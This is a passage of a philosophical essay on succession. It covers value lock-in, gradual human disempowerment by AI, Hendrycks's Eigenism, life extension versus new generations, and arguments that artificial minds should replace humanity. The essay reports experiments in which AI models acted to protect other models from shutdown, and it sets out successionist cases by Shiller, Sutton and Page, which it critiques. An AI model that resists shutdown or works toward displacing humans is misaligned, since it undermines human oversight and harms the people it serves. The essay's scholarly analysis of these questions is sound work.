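| Immortal rulers | Indefinite life and an unbroken hold on power | The rulers change their own minds |
| Designed citizens | Precise control over what new minds will want | Designers misjudge the results |
| Self-modification | Precise control over one's own beliefs and desires | People choose to stay open to persuasion |
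| The end of invention | Little of importance left to discover | Discoveries continue for far longer than expected |
| A single world power | No effective competitor | Factions form within it |
| Strong defences | Territory that is much easier to hold than to take | Someone invents a better attack or wins by persuasion |

Some ways of keeping values and influence support each other. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copies would drift apart over the centuries, as any long-lived person changes. But if Stalin could edit his own mind, he could give himself a fixed desire to obey certain principles and to keep that desire. He might also design citizens who sincerely loved him, which would leave him little need for the police.

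Strong defences could preserve an arrangement even if no tyrant enforced it and nobody planned for it to last. If star systems are nearly impossible to conquer, whoever settles them can keep them. The initial rule for allocating them, such as first come, first served or an auction, would then matter for as long as the stars burned.

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that rulers could start before they had any of this technology, by reaching "lock-in escape velocity". A government that can secure itself for ten years uses that time to secure another twenty, then forty, and so on. It would take 17 such stages to pass a million years. If each stage had a 90% chance of success, the government would have about a one in six chance of completing them all. If the chance of failure began at 10% and halved at every stage, it would have about a four in five chance. So the plan depends on the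 government getting better at holding power faster than the stages get longer.

He offers the American founders as a possible real example, since their liberal values have survived for about 250 years "in modified but recognisable form". The modifications included the abolition of slavery, which the original Constitution protected. The period is also a short test, because it covers only about ten generations, and a population that passed on 99% of its values each generation would still have about 90% of them left.

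People have tried to fix beliefs in place by force, but it is easier to destroy a rival's values for good than to make one's own permanent. A crusade that began in 1209 killed around 200,000 Cathars, a heretical Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 none were left in Europe. Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass in England, yet millions of Catholics live there today.

MacAskill isn't confident that any of the mechanisms will work. He personally estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the present uncertainty about how good the future will be. He makes a good case that the usual causes of change could be removed, but removing nearly all of them at once is much harder, and even one left in place might restart the drift. Success would also preserve the values of whoever held power at the time, who might have little in common with the rest of humanity.

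### Losing influence without a fight

Humans might also lose their influence without any conflict with machines. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and music needs singers and listeners. If machines filled more of these roles, each institution would have less reason to respond to human wishes. This could happen without any machine seeking power. For example, a shop might replace its clerks to keep up with the shop next door, and a ministry might let software draft its rules because the drafts are better.

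The three systems might also weaken each other. Companies that depend on machines would lobby for laws that suit machines, and machine-made films and friends would influence what voters wanted. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without machines gaining it, since disruption alone may be enough. People can also be rich and comfortable but, like the mountain gorillas, have no say in their future.

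Oil states are the usual comparison. Governments that live on oil money need little from their citizens and have tended to be less accountable. Norway is an exception. It was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is. Institutions can evidently keep serving people they no longer need for revenue, at least for a few decades, though Norway's officials are Norwegians themselves and have to live with the results.

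A common reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people would have advanced AI working for them too. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had set out the reasoning in 2019. If humans begin with most of the world's resources, and their AI systems are loyal and as capable as any others, humans can copy whatever strategy their rivals use and so keep their share. If these systems warned people that they were losing influence, people could vote or invest accordingly.

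In a follow-up post, Kulveit compared many such replies to a shell game, in which the hard part of the problem is always under some other shell. If the economy no longer depends on people, the state is supposed to protect them. If the state no longer depends on them either, voters are supposed to restrain it, even though machines may by then be shaping what voters think. The criticism is fair to anyone who relies on an institution without explaining what keeps it loyal. Christiano's argument does identify what is needed, but the conditions are demanding: people must own the resources, their assistants must be loyal, and loyalty to humans must bring almost no competitive disadvantage. If looking after humans slowed an owner's growth by 1% a year, the owner would slowly lose ground to competitors who didn't do it, as in the selection model.

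### Would successors protect their predecessors?

If humans did lose their influence, they would depend on the goodwill of whoever had gained it. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, argues that successors would have selfish reasons to protect them. The theory says that an agent should value an outcome by adding up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how much of the agent's own identity each of them carries:

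*S* = Σ *c* × *w*

Here *w* is an individual's wellbeing and *c* is their connectedness to the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. A parent is highly connected to a child, and an AI that had worked with one person for years might be highly connected to that person. The simplest version of the theory divides the credit for each piece of information equally among all who carry it, to avoid counting the same thing many times. Burning 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet* would therefore lose almost nothing, because the remaining copy would receive the credit that all thousand had shared.

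This rule protects a person only to the extent that she holds something the AI values and has not recorded. Suppose that 20% of an AI's identity is history it shares with a woman, and that both of them remember all of it. She gets credit for 10% and the AI for 90%. If her wellbeing is 5 and the AI's is 8, the total is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.7. If she dies, the AI carries everything and the total rises to 8. Now suppose that half of the shared history exists only in her. She gets credit for 15%, the total is 7.55, and her death reduces it to 7.2. An AI with a perfect memory would therefore have little to lose from her death. Hendrycks suggests giving extra weight to people who are hard to reconstruct, but a good enough archive weakens that protection too.

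Hendrycks also accepts that connectedness fades as information passes down a long chain. An AI that worked with someone's grandmother may care about the family, but its distant successors would have much less of this motive. For them, the argument depends on insurance. Today's leading AI will eventually become obsolete and need care itself, so it has reason to support a norm of caring for predecessors. Future communities could give less of their scarce computing power to minds that had abandoned their predecessors. Hendrycks calls a mind's claim on this support its continuation standing.

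The arrangement's great strength is that, in principle, it can protect a predecessor who has no power at all. Later generations do the punishing by withholding help, and they lose nothing by doing so. Pensions work in a similar way. A retired nurse cannot make today's workers support her, but they pay partly because they expect younger people to support them later.

Whether a successor gains by protecting humans depends on how much abandoning them would lower its own chance of being protected later. If that later protection is worth a hundred times the resources needed to protect humans, protecting them is worthwhile when abandoning them would lower the chance by more than one percentage point. This threshold seems low, since a civilisation that ran on a whole solar system could presumably spare one planet. But abandoning humans may not lower that chance at all, because successors could adopt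 a narrower norm of protecting only earlier machines, which would give them the same protection using fewer resources.

Hendrycks expects other AIs to distrust any system that discards weaker partners. Human history doesn't give this much support. The Spartans were famous for respecting the old, and reserved 28 of the 30 seats on their highest council for men over sixty. Their magistrates also declared war every year on the helots, who farmed their land, so that killing one would not count as murder. Spartans didn't conclude that their fellow citizens would abandon them in old age. Hendrycks also cites experiments in which AI models preferred systems with traits like their own and acted to protect other models from being shut down. These results fit a norm of protecting one's own kind at least as well as a norm of protecting weaker partners in general.

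Successors could also honour the wider norm with little effort by keeping humanity in storage. Hendrycks wants the community to protect living people as they are and to use archives only as a safety net. But he also proposes that a community wake dormant minds in proportion to the evidence that they would do good. By the standards of much more capable beings, humans might always be among the last to be woken.

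A powerless predecessor is therefore safe only if later generations continue to count it among their own predecessors. Hendrycks calls present humanity "Generation Zero" because it can still build that attitude into the first AIs. After that, the attitude would have to pass through perhaps thousands of generations of machines, and if it changed along the way, humans could not restore it.

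## Long lives or new generations

Every generation so far has died and left its place to its children. If medicine could stop ageing, people could stay, but in a full world each extra century of their lives would take up room that a new person might have had. Choosing between long lives and new generations is the simplest moral test of succession because everyone involved is human, so the choice doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious or whether Martians belong to humanity.

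Suppose there is room for 10 billion people at a time over the next 1,000 years. To keep the sums simple, assume that the first 10 billion are all babies at the start and that every year of life is equally good. If those 10 billion survive the whole period, they live 1,000 years each. If people instead live 80 years and their children replace them, 125 billion people live. Either way, there are 10 trillion years of life.

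The most common impersonal view, the total view, judges an outcome by the sum of all the good in it, whoever has it. On this view, the two futures are equally good if every year of life is equally good. But a year at the age of 400 may be worse than a year at 20. If every year after the eightieth is worth a tenth less, a long life is worth 80 + 0.9 × 920 = 908 good years, and new generations have the higher total. Deaths may also matter in themselves, since they interrupt plans and leave people grieving. There are 10 billion deaths in the future with long lives and 125 billion in the one with new generations. If each death subtracts more than eight good years, long lives have the higher total. The last row below sets the loss at ten.

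| Assumption | Total for long lives | Total for new generations | Gain from a long life to each of the first 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years equally good | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 920 good years |
| Years after 80 worth a tenth less | 9.08 trillion | 10 trillion | 828 good years |
| The same, and each death costs ten good years | 8.98 trillion | 8.75 trillion | 828 good years |

On the person-affecting view, only the last column matters. Only the first 10 billion people exist in both futures, and long lives are far better for them in every row. Each of them dies once either way, so the loss from death cancels out. The other 115 billion people lose nothing by never being born. The ranking would reverse only if the extra years were worse than nothing, or if a thousand years without any babies made the first 10 billion miserable, which is possible.

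The person-affecting ranking also depends on when the choice takes effect. If the thousand years began in 2300, no one alive today would still be living, and the policy would influence who was conceived. The two futures would then have no people in common, so neither would be better for anyone.

### Singer's pill

In 1991 Peter Singer asked whether research into ageing should serve present individuals, future individuals or the species. The philosopher Russell Blackford, writing for IEET (2009), a think tank on emerging technologies, describes the drug that Singer imagined. It has no effect in youth, but from middle age it slows ageing so that people live to about 150 rather than 75. In the extra decades they are about as healthy as people in their sixties or seventies today. These years are somewhat less happy than the earlier ones, perhaps because life has lost some of its freshness, but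 they are still well worth having. Because resources are limited, only half as many people can be born.

Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* reports Blackford's arithmetic for the long-lived society. A billion people who average 4.5 units of happiness a year for 150 years have 675 billion units in total, while two billion people with 5 units a year for 75 years would have 750 billion. Singer concluded that "we should recommend against any further development of the anti-aging drug".

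Present individuals would gain from the drug if it came in time, and the species would survive with or without it. "Future individuals" could mean only the people who will actually be born, each of whom would have a better life with the drug, or it could also include those whom the drug would keep from being born. Singer counts the second group in his total, and his conclusion depends on doing so.

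Blackford (2007), in *Double your life span*, objects that everyone who takes the drug is better off for it, unlike overfishing, where each person's sensible choice leaves everybody worse off. He sees no reason to accept a duty to maximise the sum of happiness when nobody in the society with more happiness per person needs our pity. Benevolence, in his view, means wanting whatever lives there are to go well. Taken alone, that aim would favour a thousand extremely lucky people over ten billion slightly less lucky ones. Blackford's answer is that he also values knowledge, art and complex cultures, and a thousand people could not sustain much of those.

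In *Superlongevity and utilitarianism*, Walker (2007) disputes Singer's facts instead. Surveys suggest that people are least happy around forty and become happier afterwards, and Walker expects the happiest people to be the most likely to take the drug. No survey includes people aged 140, so there is little evidence about the years in dispute. But Singer's result is fragile, because the same calculation would favour the drug if the later years were even slightly happier than the earlier ones.

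Singer later sounded more favourable to longer lives. In *Do We Really Want to Live to Be 1000 Years*, Singer (2012) backed the anti-ageing research promoted by Aubrey de Grey because even a small chance of success would make it a better bet than areas of medicine that are much better funded. He also offered a reason for preferring fewer, longer lives, which was that people who never exist cannot know what they are missing. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Peter Singer's Raging Inconsistency* (2012) accused him of inconsistency about people not yet conceived. Singer's reason is weak because the dead don't know what they are missing either. A better reason would be that a person who dies had something to lose.

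### What a new person adds

The philosopher John Broome imagined a couple who can either extend their child's life or have another baby. Most people would choose to extend the life of the child they have, even if the total happiness were the same. *Life Extension versus Replacement* (Arrhenius, 2008) examines two theories that might explain this preference and rejects both.

Broome's own theory subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from the value of each life before adding the lives up. This has the same effect on the total as counting a fixed loss for each death, since everyone who lives dies once. The difficulty is that the amount must be large. Suppose a couple's only child will live for eighty very good years if they have no more children, but if they have another baby, the first child will die at forty-one and the second will live to eighty. With a critical level of forty very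 good years, the first option scores 40 and the second scores 1 + 40 = 41, so the couple should have the baby. The critical level must be even higher to avoid this conclusion.

A high critical level can make it better to create a few people in torment than many people with good lives, which Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion. If the level is forty very good years, adding a thousand people who each have the equivalent of thirty-nine makes the world worse by 1,000. Adding ten people whose lives are as bad as fifty very good years are good makes it worse by only 900. Averaging happiness instead of adding it up also favours long lives, but on that view adding miserable people to an even more miserable population can be an improvement.

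The second theory starts from the person-affecting thought that letting the existing child die is wrong because she is worse off than she could have been. But comparing outcomes only by their effects on people who exist in both can produce a circular ranking. Suppose Ann has 10 units of happiness and Ben 5 in the first outcome, Ben has 10 and Cleo 5 in the second, and Cleo has 10 and Ann 5 in the third. The second outcome ranks above the first because it is better for Ben, the third ranks above the second because it is better for Cleo, and the first ranks above the third because it is better for Ann.

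Arrhenius therefore considers a mixed theory, which adds up everyone's happiness and then subtracts something for each person who is worse off than they could have been. This breaks the circle and favours long lives when the totals are equal, but it doesn't always protect the living. Suppose ten people could have 10 units each, or could have 1 each alongside two hundred newcomers who also have 1 each. The second outcome contains 210 units. Subtracting the 90 that the original ten have lost leaves 120, which is still more than the 100 in the first outcome. Making such losses outweigh any gain to newcomers would protect the ten, but then sparing one person a pinprick would matter more than whether a vast number of future people had wonderful lives or barely tolerable ones.

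Some philosophers adopt a stricter rule about adding people. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* sets out a principle that it is wrong to add people if those who will exist anyway would be best off with no one added. In the full world, this would make it wrong to have a baby unless the baby brought existing people enough joy to make up for the room it took.

McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*, criticises another attempt, by Singer, to show that a new person cannot make up for the loss of an existing one. Singer treated each unsatisfied preference as a debit that is merely cancelled when the preference is satisfied. On this view, creating a new person adds a lifetime of debits that can at best all be cancelled, so it cannot make up for a death. But the view also implies that even a very happy new life is no better than no life at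 all. McMahan rejects the debit view but still holds, on other grounds, that persons are not replaceable.

Ordinary preferences do not fit any of these theories neatly. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, describes an unpublished survey of 198 members of the British public. Given a choice between 2 million people living 100 years and 64 million living 75 years, 69% chose the smaller population, although it would have only one twenty-fourth as many years of life in total. But when the choice was between 2 million people living 200 years and 8 million living 150, 64% chose the larger population. The sample is small, and few respondents are likely to have thought about such questions before. Still, Broome was similarly unsure whether giving a hundred-year-old another century was better than giving a new person a hundred-year life,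 though his theory implies that it is.

### Fewer births instead of shorter lives

John Harris, a British bioethicist, thinks we should keep extending lives and, if the world fills up, limit births. As Savulescu reports, Harris argues that to save a life is only to postpone a death. A doctor who cures an eighty-year-old's pneumonia postpones her death, and so would a doctor who stopped her from ageing. Harris thinks that if we ought to do the first, we ought to do the second, for as long as people want to go on living. In *Intimations of Immortality*, he suggests that bodies able to repair their own damage might in principle live indefinitely. He called the alternative "generational cleansing", in which a society decides how long people may reasonably live and then makes sure they die.

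Duties to save lives have limits when resources are scarce, and Harris himself proposed one. Under his "fair innings" argument, people have an equal claim to life-saving treatment until they have lived about seventy years. A woman of nine hundred would be far past that limit. But the argument is about sharing between people who exist, and no one is deprived of a fair innings by never being conceived.

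If people lived far longer, preventing large population growth would require limiting couples to fewer than two children. *Life Extension?* (2013), a blog post responding to Singer, describes a world where each couple has two children at thirty and everyone dies at ninety. A couple's line settles at six living people. If everyone lived to nine hundred and had children at the same age, it would settle at sixty. With one child per couple, each generation would be half the size of the last, so even if nobody ever died, the total would never exceed twice the first generation (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2). China's one-child policy, which lasted from about 1980 to 2015, showed that a state can restrict births, but its enforcement included forced abortions and sterilisations.

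The American philosopher John K. Davis accepts that life extension may require limits on reproduction. In *Life Extension and Overpopulation*, he defends these limits against the objection that societies would probably fail to impose them, and that radical life extension would therefore probably be wrong. A partial remedy is to offer the treatment only to people who agree to have few or no children. They would give something up in return for a longer life, but a promise to stay childless is hard to enforce over centuries.

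Davis also considers people who cannot get the treatment. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2018), he measures how much worse their deaths become by multiplying the extra years by the chance of getting them. A person with a 20% chance of a hundred extra years loses twenty more years by dying. Davis thinks this harm is real but too small to outweigh liberty, since nobody would ban an expensive cancer drug because some patients could not afford it. The comparison works for inequality, but less well for crowding, because a rich patient who lives nine extra centuries in a full world might limit other people's freedom to have children, which a cancer drug does not do.

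In *New Methuselahs*, a review of Davis's 2018 book of the same name, Agar describes Davis as optimistic and inclined to play down bad effects on society. Davis wants governments to speed up research into extending life. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, sees no reason to prefer a society that divides the same amount of life among fewer people, and so no justification for spending public money to lengthen the normal lifespan. This reply would be sound if the research could change only the length of life, but *Tragedy and delight* points out that slowing ageing would also greatly reduce illness at any given age. If a government blocked efforts to slow ageing to stop people reaching 150, many seventy-year-olds would have strokes and dementia that they could have avoided.

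### People who see the world for the first time

Even if the first 10 billion were perfectly happy for all 1,000 years, something might be missing, because nobody would have been young since the first century. Hannah Arendt, a German-American political theorist, argued in *The Human Condition* (1958) that everyone who is born can begin something nobody could have predicted. She called this natality and thought that political freedom was rooted in it. Her friend Hans Jonas, a philosopher, applied the idea to ageing in "The Burden and Blessing of Mortality" (1992). He thought that newcomers wonder at things their elders stopped noticing long ago, and that people must die to make room for them.

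Some evidence suggests that the old can hold back newcomers. In "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019), Pierre Azoulay and two other economists studied 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while other researchers published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still active in the field. Retirement might have had the same effect, however.

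The best answer to Arendt and Jonas is that if newcomers were worth so much, we should want even shorter lives. Lives of forty years would fit 250 billion people into the same thousand years, with twice as many newcomers, but nobody recommends this. Jonas could say that roughly the present lifespan strikes the right balance, but he would then have to explain why the right length happens to be the one that evolution, sanitation and antibiotics have given us, when life expectancy at birth around 1800 was about thirty. His argument is much stronger against having no births at all. Even with lives of 500 years, 20 billion people would fit into the thousand years, and half of them would be newcomers.

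Jonas and the American bioethicist Leon Kass both called mortality a blessing. *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* argues that we cannot be confident whether life without ageing would be better or worse than ours. That counts against Jonas and Kass as much as against enthusiasts for ageless life, but the paper concludes that it is irrational to devote ourselves to ending ageing. This goes too far, since people could try living to 120 and judge from that experience whether to try for 200.

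### Williams on boredom

Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a 1922 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, has taken an elixir that has kept her at forty-two for three hundred years. She has become cold and bored, and she refuses another dose. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Bernard Williams argued that this was not just a quirk of her temperament. In his view, people have reason to go on living because of what he called categorical desires, such as the desire to finish a book or to see a child grow up. These are more than desires about how things should go if one happens to be alive.

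Williams thought that endless life presents a dilemma. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could matter to someone with that character will eventually have happened to her, and she will be bored. If her character changes enough to give her new categorical desires, the person she becomes may care about nothing she cares about now, and she has little reason to look forward to that life as her own.

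John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, replied in 1994 that many pleasures can be repeated. Climbing a mountain just to prove that you can may be worth doing only once, but people don't tire of good meals, music, sex and prayer if they leave some time in between. A mix of such pleasures might satisfy someone indefinitely without any change in their character. On the other half of the dilemma, people's aims already change between twenty and seventy, usually because one interest leads to another, and few seventy-year-olds think they should have died when they no longer had their earlier aims. Elina's case is also a poor guide to long life in general, because she is the only person who has lived so long, she has to keep it secret, and everyone she loved has died.

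Even if Williams is right about eternity, a thousand years may not be long enough for the problem to arise. *Life Extension and the Badness of Death* (Mosakas, 2025) applies to longer lives the view that death is bad for someone because of the good it takes away. On that view, someone who had exhausted every interest might lose nothing by dying. But Alexandre Erler, writing on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, points out that advocates of life extension do not typically want to force it on anyone. A person who was bored at six hundred could stop the treatment and make room for someone else. Williams gives her a reason to want that option, but he does not give other people a reason to make her take it.

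### From generations to larger successions

Anyone who accepts the tie in the first row of the table accepts that one set of people can replace another without any overall loss. This reasoning doesn't depend on the newcomers being human, so someone who is content to be followed by strangers but not by machines needs another reason, such as doubt that the machines are conscious or partiality to humans.

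The person-affecting view strongly protects people alive now but does not protect humanity as such. It implies that a replacement that cuts their lives short is wrong, but gives little reason to object to one in which the last humans die peacefully and childless in 2400. *Extension and replacement* (Masny, 2025) proposes an account of when extension is better than replacement that applies to humanity as well as to persons and animals. Such an account has to explain why prolonging humanity is like prolonging a life, even though humanity has no experiences of its own to miss.

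A new generation is also easier to accept than a larger succession because parents usually want their children, spend about twenty years bringing them up, and teach them a language, manners and many prejudices. Children depend on their parents first, and their parents have to depend on them only later. By the time a daughter takes over her mother's farm, the two have known each other for decades, and the mother has influenced her more than she has influenced anyone else. Successors that arrived fully grown, with characters shaped by a company's engineers, would be strangers to most of the people they displaced.

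Parents normally die of old age or illness, without anyone killing them to make room. The table compares two histories by what they contain, so apart from the fear and grief, its totals would be the same if officials shot everyone on their eightieth birthday. Almost everyone thinks the killing would matter more than the totals. In a passage Arrhenius quotes, de Grey denies any moral distinction between acting to shorten a life and not acting to extend it. If he is right, then once a drug against ageing exists, withholding it to make room for new generations is morally no different from the shootings. Most people would resist that conclusion, but they would have to do so by defending the distinction between killing and letting die, because in both cases the old are dead at eighty and there is room for the young.

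## The case for welcoming successors

Most people accept that their children will one day take their place, and some think we should feel the same about artificial minds.

1. How good a future is depends on what the lives in it contain, whoever lives them.
2. Successors could live better lives than humans do, or achieve more.
3. There is only so much land, energy and material, so whatever sustains humans could have sustained successors instead.
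4. A future of successors would therefore be better than a future of humans like us.

The first premise is the impersonal view. It does not by itself show that humans should give up their place to successors, although many people draw that conclusion. A new hospital might do a town more good than its old library, but that is a reason to close the library only if the hospital cannot be built anywhere else.

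### Shiller's proposal

The fullest defence of the whole argument is *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds with any morally relevant feature of natural ones, including consciousness, so that artificial creatures could fall in love or write novels about self-doubt. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our vices. We age, want things we cannot have and treat outsiders badly partly because evolution shaped us to survive and not to be happy, and designers would not have to copy these traits.

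Shiller adds the Future Beneficence Principle, that we should make later generations much better off whenever we would sacrifice comparatively little, even if our choice changes who will be born. He derives it from a more widely accepted principle, that we should not benefit ourselves if this would make future generations worse off by far more than we gain. For example, it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for profit, even though most of the people who suffered would owe their existence to our decision.

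Shiller gives two reasons for treating these principles alike. First, people tend to think that making someone worse off is worse than failing to make them better off. But if nearly every policy changes who is born, our choices rarely make any particular future person worse off. We only choose between a population with more wellbeing and a different one with less, so it is hard to see why one choice would count as harming and the other as not helping. Second, most large policies have some bad effects in the far future, so if morality counted those effects but not the good ones, it would forbid nearly everything.

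The second reason proves less than he needs. It shows that good effects must be able to make up for bad ones, but someone could accept that and still see no reason to create happy beings where there would otherwise be none. For example, a builder who floods a neighbour's garden can make up for it with a new fence without owing fences to everyone else on the street.

Shiller also draws on Savulescu's view that parents should choose the possible child likely to have the best life. This seems to favour artificial children if they would live better than biological ones. Shiller concludes that once we can design creatures who live significantly better than we do and use resources more efficiently, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote our resources to those creatures.

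The proposal is gentler than it sounds, because Shiller rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be much smaller than the last, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. People might keep the right to have children. Shiller claims only that making way for artificial successors would be "the good and decent thing", and leaves open whether it would be wrong not to. In a footnote, he finds it about as plausible that we should also replace all animal life on Earth, which would end wild animal suffering.

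One objection is that struggle and imperfection make lives better. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial creatures as many obstacles as were good for them, and that it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had the right number. Nobody teaches children to be bad with money so that they will enjoy being solvent later. Others would rather improve humans, but Shiller answers that human bodies are hard to repair because nobody designed them, and that even a perfected human would need farmland. Another objection is that humans add to the world's variety. Shiller thinks artificial creatures could be far more varied, but he allows that we could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities.

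That concession changes the thesis. If small communities of humans can remain with trivial loss, the argument does not require extinction, and Shiller has defended a very lopsided version of the addition case. His assumption about vices is also doubtful, since nobody yet knows how to give a very capable system exactly the character its makers intend. He acknowledges that readers who cannot accept the conclusion may take the argument as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

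### Who else welcomes succession

Shiller's case rests on wellbeing, but others seem to care more about intelligence. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told Jacobin for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that biological extinction was not the point, and that our understanding, our intelligence and "our consciousness, if you will" could "go on without meat humans". He mentions consciousness almost as an afterthought, but it is far from obvious that whatever carried on our intelligence would feel anything.

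Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's 2015 birthday party for preferring humans to future digital life. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a press account of the quarrel, in which Musk replied that he was pro-human. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark describes Page as believing that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* counts Page among people who are not bothered by human extinction, some of whom hope to bring it about. The evidence about Page is mostly second-hand and does not show that he wants anyone to die.

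Some people emphasise that succession will happen whether or not anyone approves. Alexander quotes a website on which effective accelerationists, who favour faster technological progress, treat that progress as inevitable and profess "no affinity for biological humans". People can combine this view with either of the others, as Sutton does.

Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes people who hold such views now. It opens at an invitation-only symposium on the "Worthy Successor". Daniel Faggella, the entrepreneur who promotes this idea, uses the term for an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed at the symposium, saying he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Vox's introduction to a podcast interview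 with Samuel called AI successionism a growing movement that borrows from old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit argues that thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and that people can relieve the pain by coming to see replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may well explain why the idea spreads, but it does not show that the idea is false, and the opposing belief that humans will always matter most is also comforting.

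### Intelligence that nobody feels

If wellbeing is what matters, successors probably have to be conscious for the argument to work. Sauchelli doubts that digital beings could have our kind of consciousness. Shiller anticipated this doubt, arguing that if artificial neurons did everything natural ones do, creatures built from them would behave as we do, and we would be under considerable pressure to think that they had experiences too. He compares this to how we judge that animals are conscious. But animals share our ancestry and have nervous systems much like ours, so the comparison is weaker for machines.

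Suppose that machines would have lives ten times as good as ours if they were conscious, and that there is a 20% chance that they would be. Replacing all humans would then have twice the expected value of keeping them, but also an 80% chance of leaving a world in which nobody enjoys anything. Someone who maximises expected value would have to accept this bet, which is a reason to doubt that we should maximise expected value when one mistake could ruin everything. Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, told Jacobin that people like Page and Sutton want to play "dice with humanity's future" and that this should be a crime.

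People who value intelligence for its own sake might answer that successors need not feel anything. In 2024 Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed creating artificial successors in case a pandemic or runaway climate change wiped out humanity. They seemed to allow that these successors might not be conscious. Alexandre Erler replied in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* that the idea of unconscious successors is at least coherent. If psychological continuity is enough for survival and can exist without experience, an unconscious machine could be the continuation of a person, who would then have survived human extinction. The machine might even have some of the things that make life good, such as knowledge, if those do not depend on feeling.

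Erler finds these assumptions unpersuasive and doubts that such a life would be worth much even if they held. He asks how many of us would choose extra years spent like a sleepwalker, unaware of everything we did, even if we became superb pianists or finished a novel that nobody would ever consciously read. The lack of readers matters because a dying novelist might agree to sleepwalk through her last chapters if people were waiting for them, but much of the value would then be in their reading. Erler also imagines a world full of systems like AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, which advance every field with no conscious being there to notice.

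The philosopher G. E. Moore defended a similar kind of value in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He compared a beautiful world with a heap of filth and thought it better for the beautiful one to exist, even if nobody could ever see either. By 1912 he had come to think that nothing was good in itself unless it included some consciousness. Anyone who prefers Moore's first answer can find some value in science that nobody experiences. But they may have to accept that enough centuries of chess played without consciousness would be worth more than a village of happy people.

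Valuing complexity for its own sake is even harder to defend. One standard mathematical measure of a text's complexity is the length of the shortest program that would print it. By this measure, a random string of letters as long as *Hamlet* is more complex than *Hamlet*, because it contains almost no patterns that would allow a shorter program. People who want the universe to become more complex presumably do not want it full of random letters, so they need to explain which kinds of complexity are worth having.

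Erler concludes that we would have much stronger reasons to create successors if we could assume they would be conscious. He also raises a practical objection to the insurance policy: the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction. If the threat were a rogue AI, the successors would need to stop it from interfering with them. A system that could do that could presumably have protected humans as well.

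### When succession seems inevitable

In 2025, Sutton gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons to expect succession. He argued that no single government or consensus runs the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time.

Even if Sutton is right about all this, it gives us no reason to approve. A doctor knows that all her patients will eventually die, but she doesn't conclude that their deaths are good or try to bring them forward. The forecast is also less certain than it sounds, because people sometimes hold back from using a technology without a world government to stop them. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later no one is confirmed to have cloned a person. This is only mildly encouraging, because advanced AI might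 bring people a great deal of money and power, and cloning a child would bring little of either.

If succession cannot be stopped, it makes sense to ask which successors would be best and to prepare for them, but its inevitability is not a reason to want it.

### From better to replace

Successors might be conscious and much happier than we are. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains how this could happen. It defines a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting wellbeing from resources. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans, and so fit thousands of years of experience into a single year.

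Successors might also feel more intense pleasures than we do. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating improves them by nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, and designers could correct this in successors.

Some of the other routes to high wellbeing show more about theories of wellbeing than about the future. If wellbeing consists in getting what you want, a mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars has high wellbeing, and we should create trillions of such minds. Shulman and Bostrom mention that many philosophers count only certain preferences, but think digital minds could probably have preferences that qualify.

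"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" says that, on a simple utilitarian view, once super-beneficiaries existed we ought to give them everything and let humanity perish, unless humans were still useful to them. Alexander's essay contains a good test of that conclusion. Astronomers detect an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably have hopes and dreams. If a clever trick could stop them, should we use it? Alexander bets that even Page would say yes. He doesn't think this is prejudice, any more than it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. He bases his view on people's rights to life, liberty and property.

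If Alexander is right, better replacements do not justify ending existing lives. But the alien case does not count against Shiller's version, because in that version the last humans die childless in old age and nobody violates their rights. The objection to Shiller is that humans may not need to die out at all. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the resources of a very rich future.

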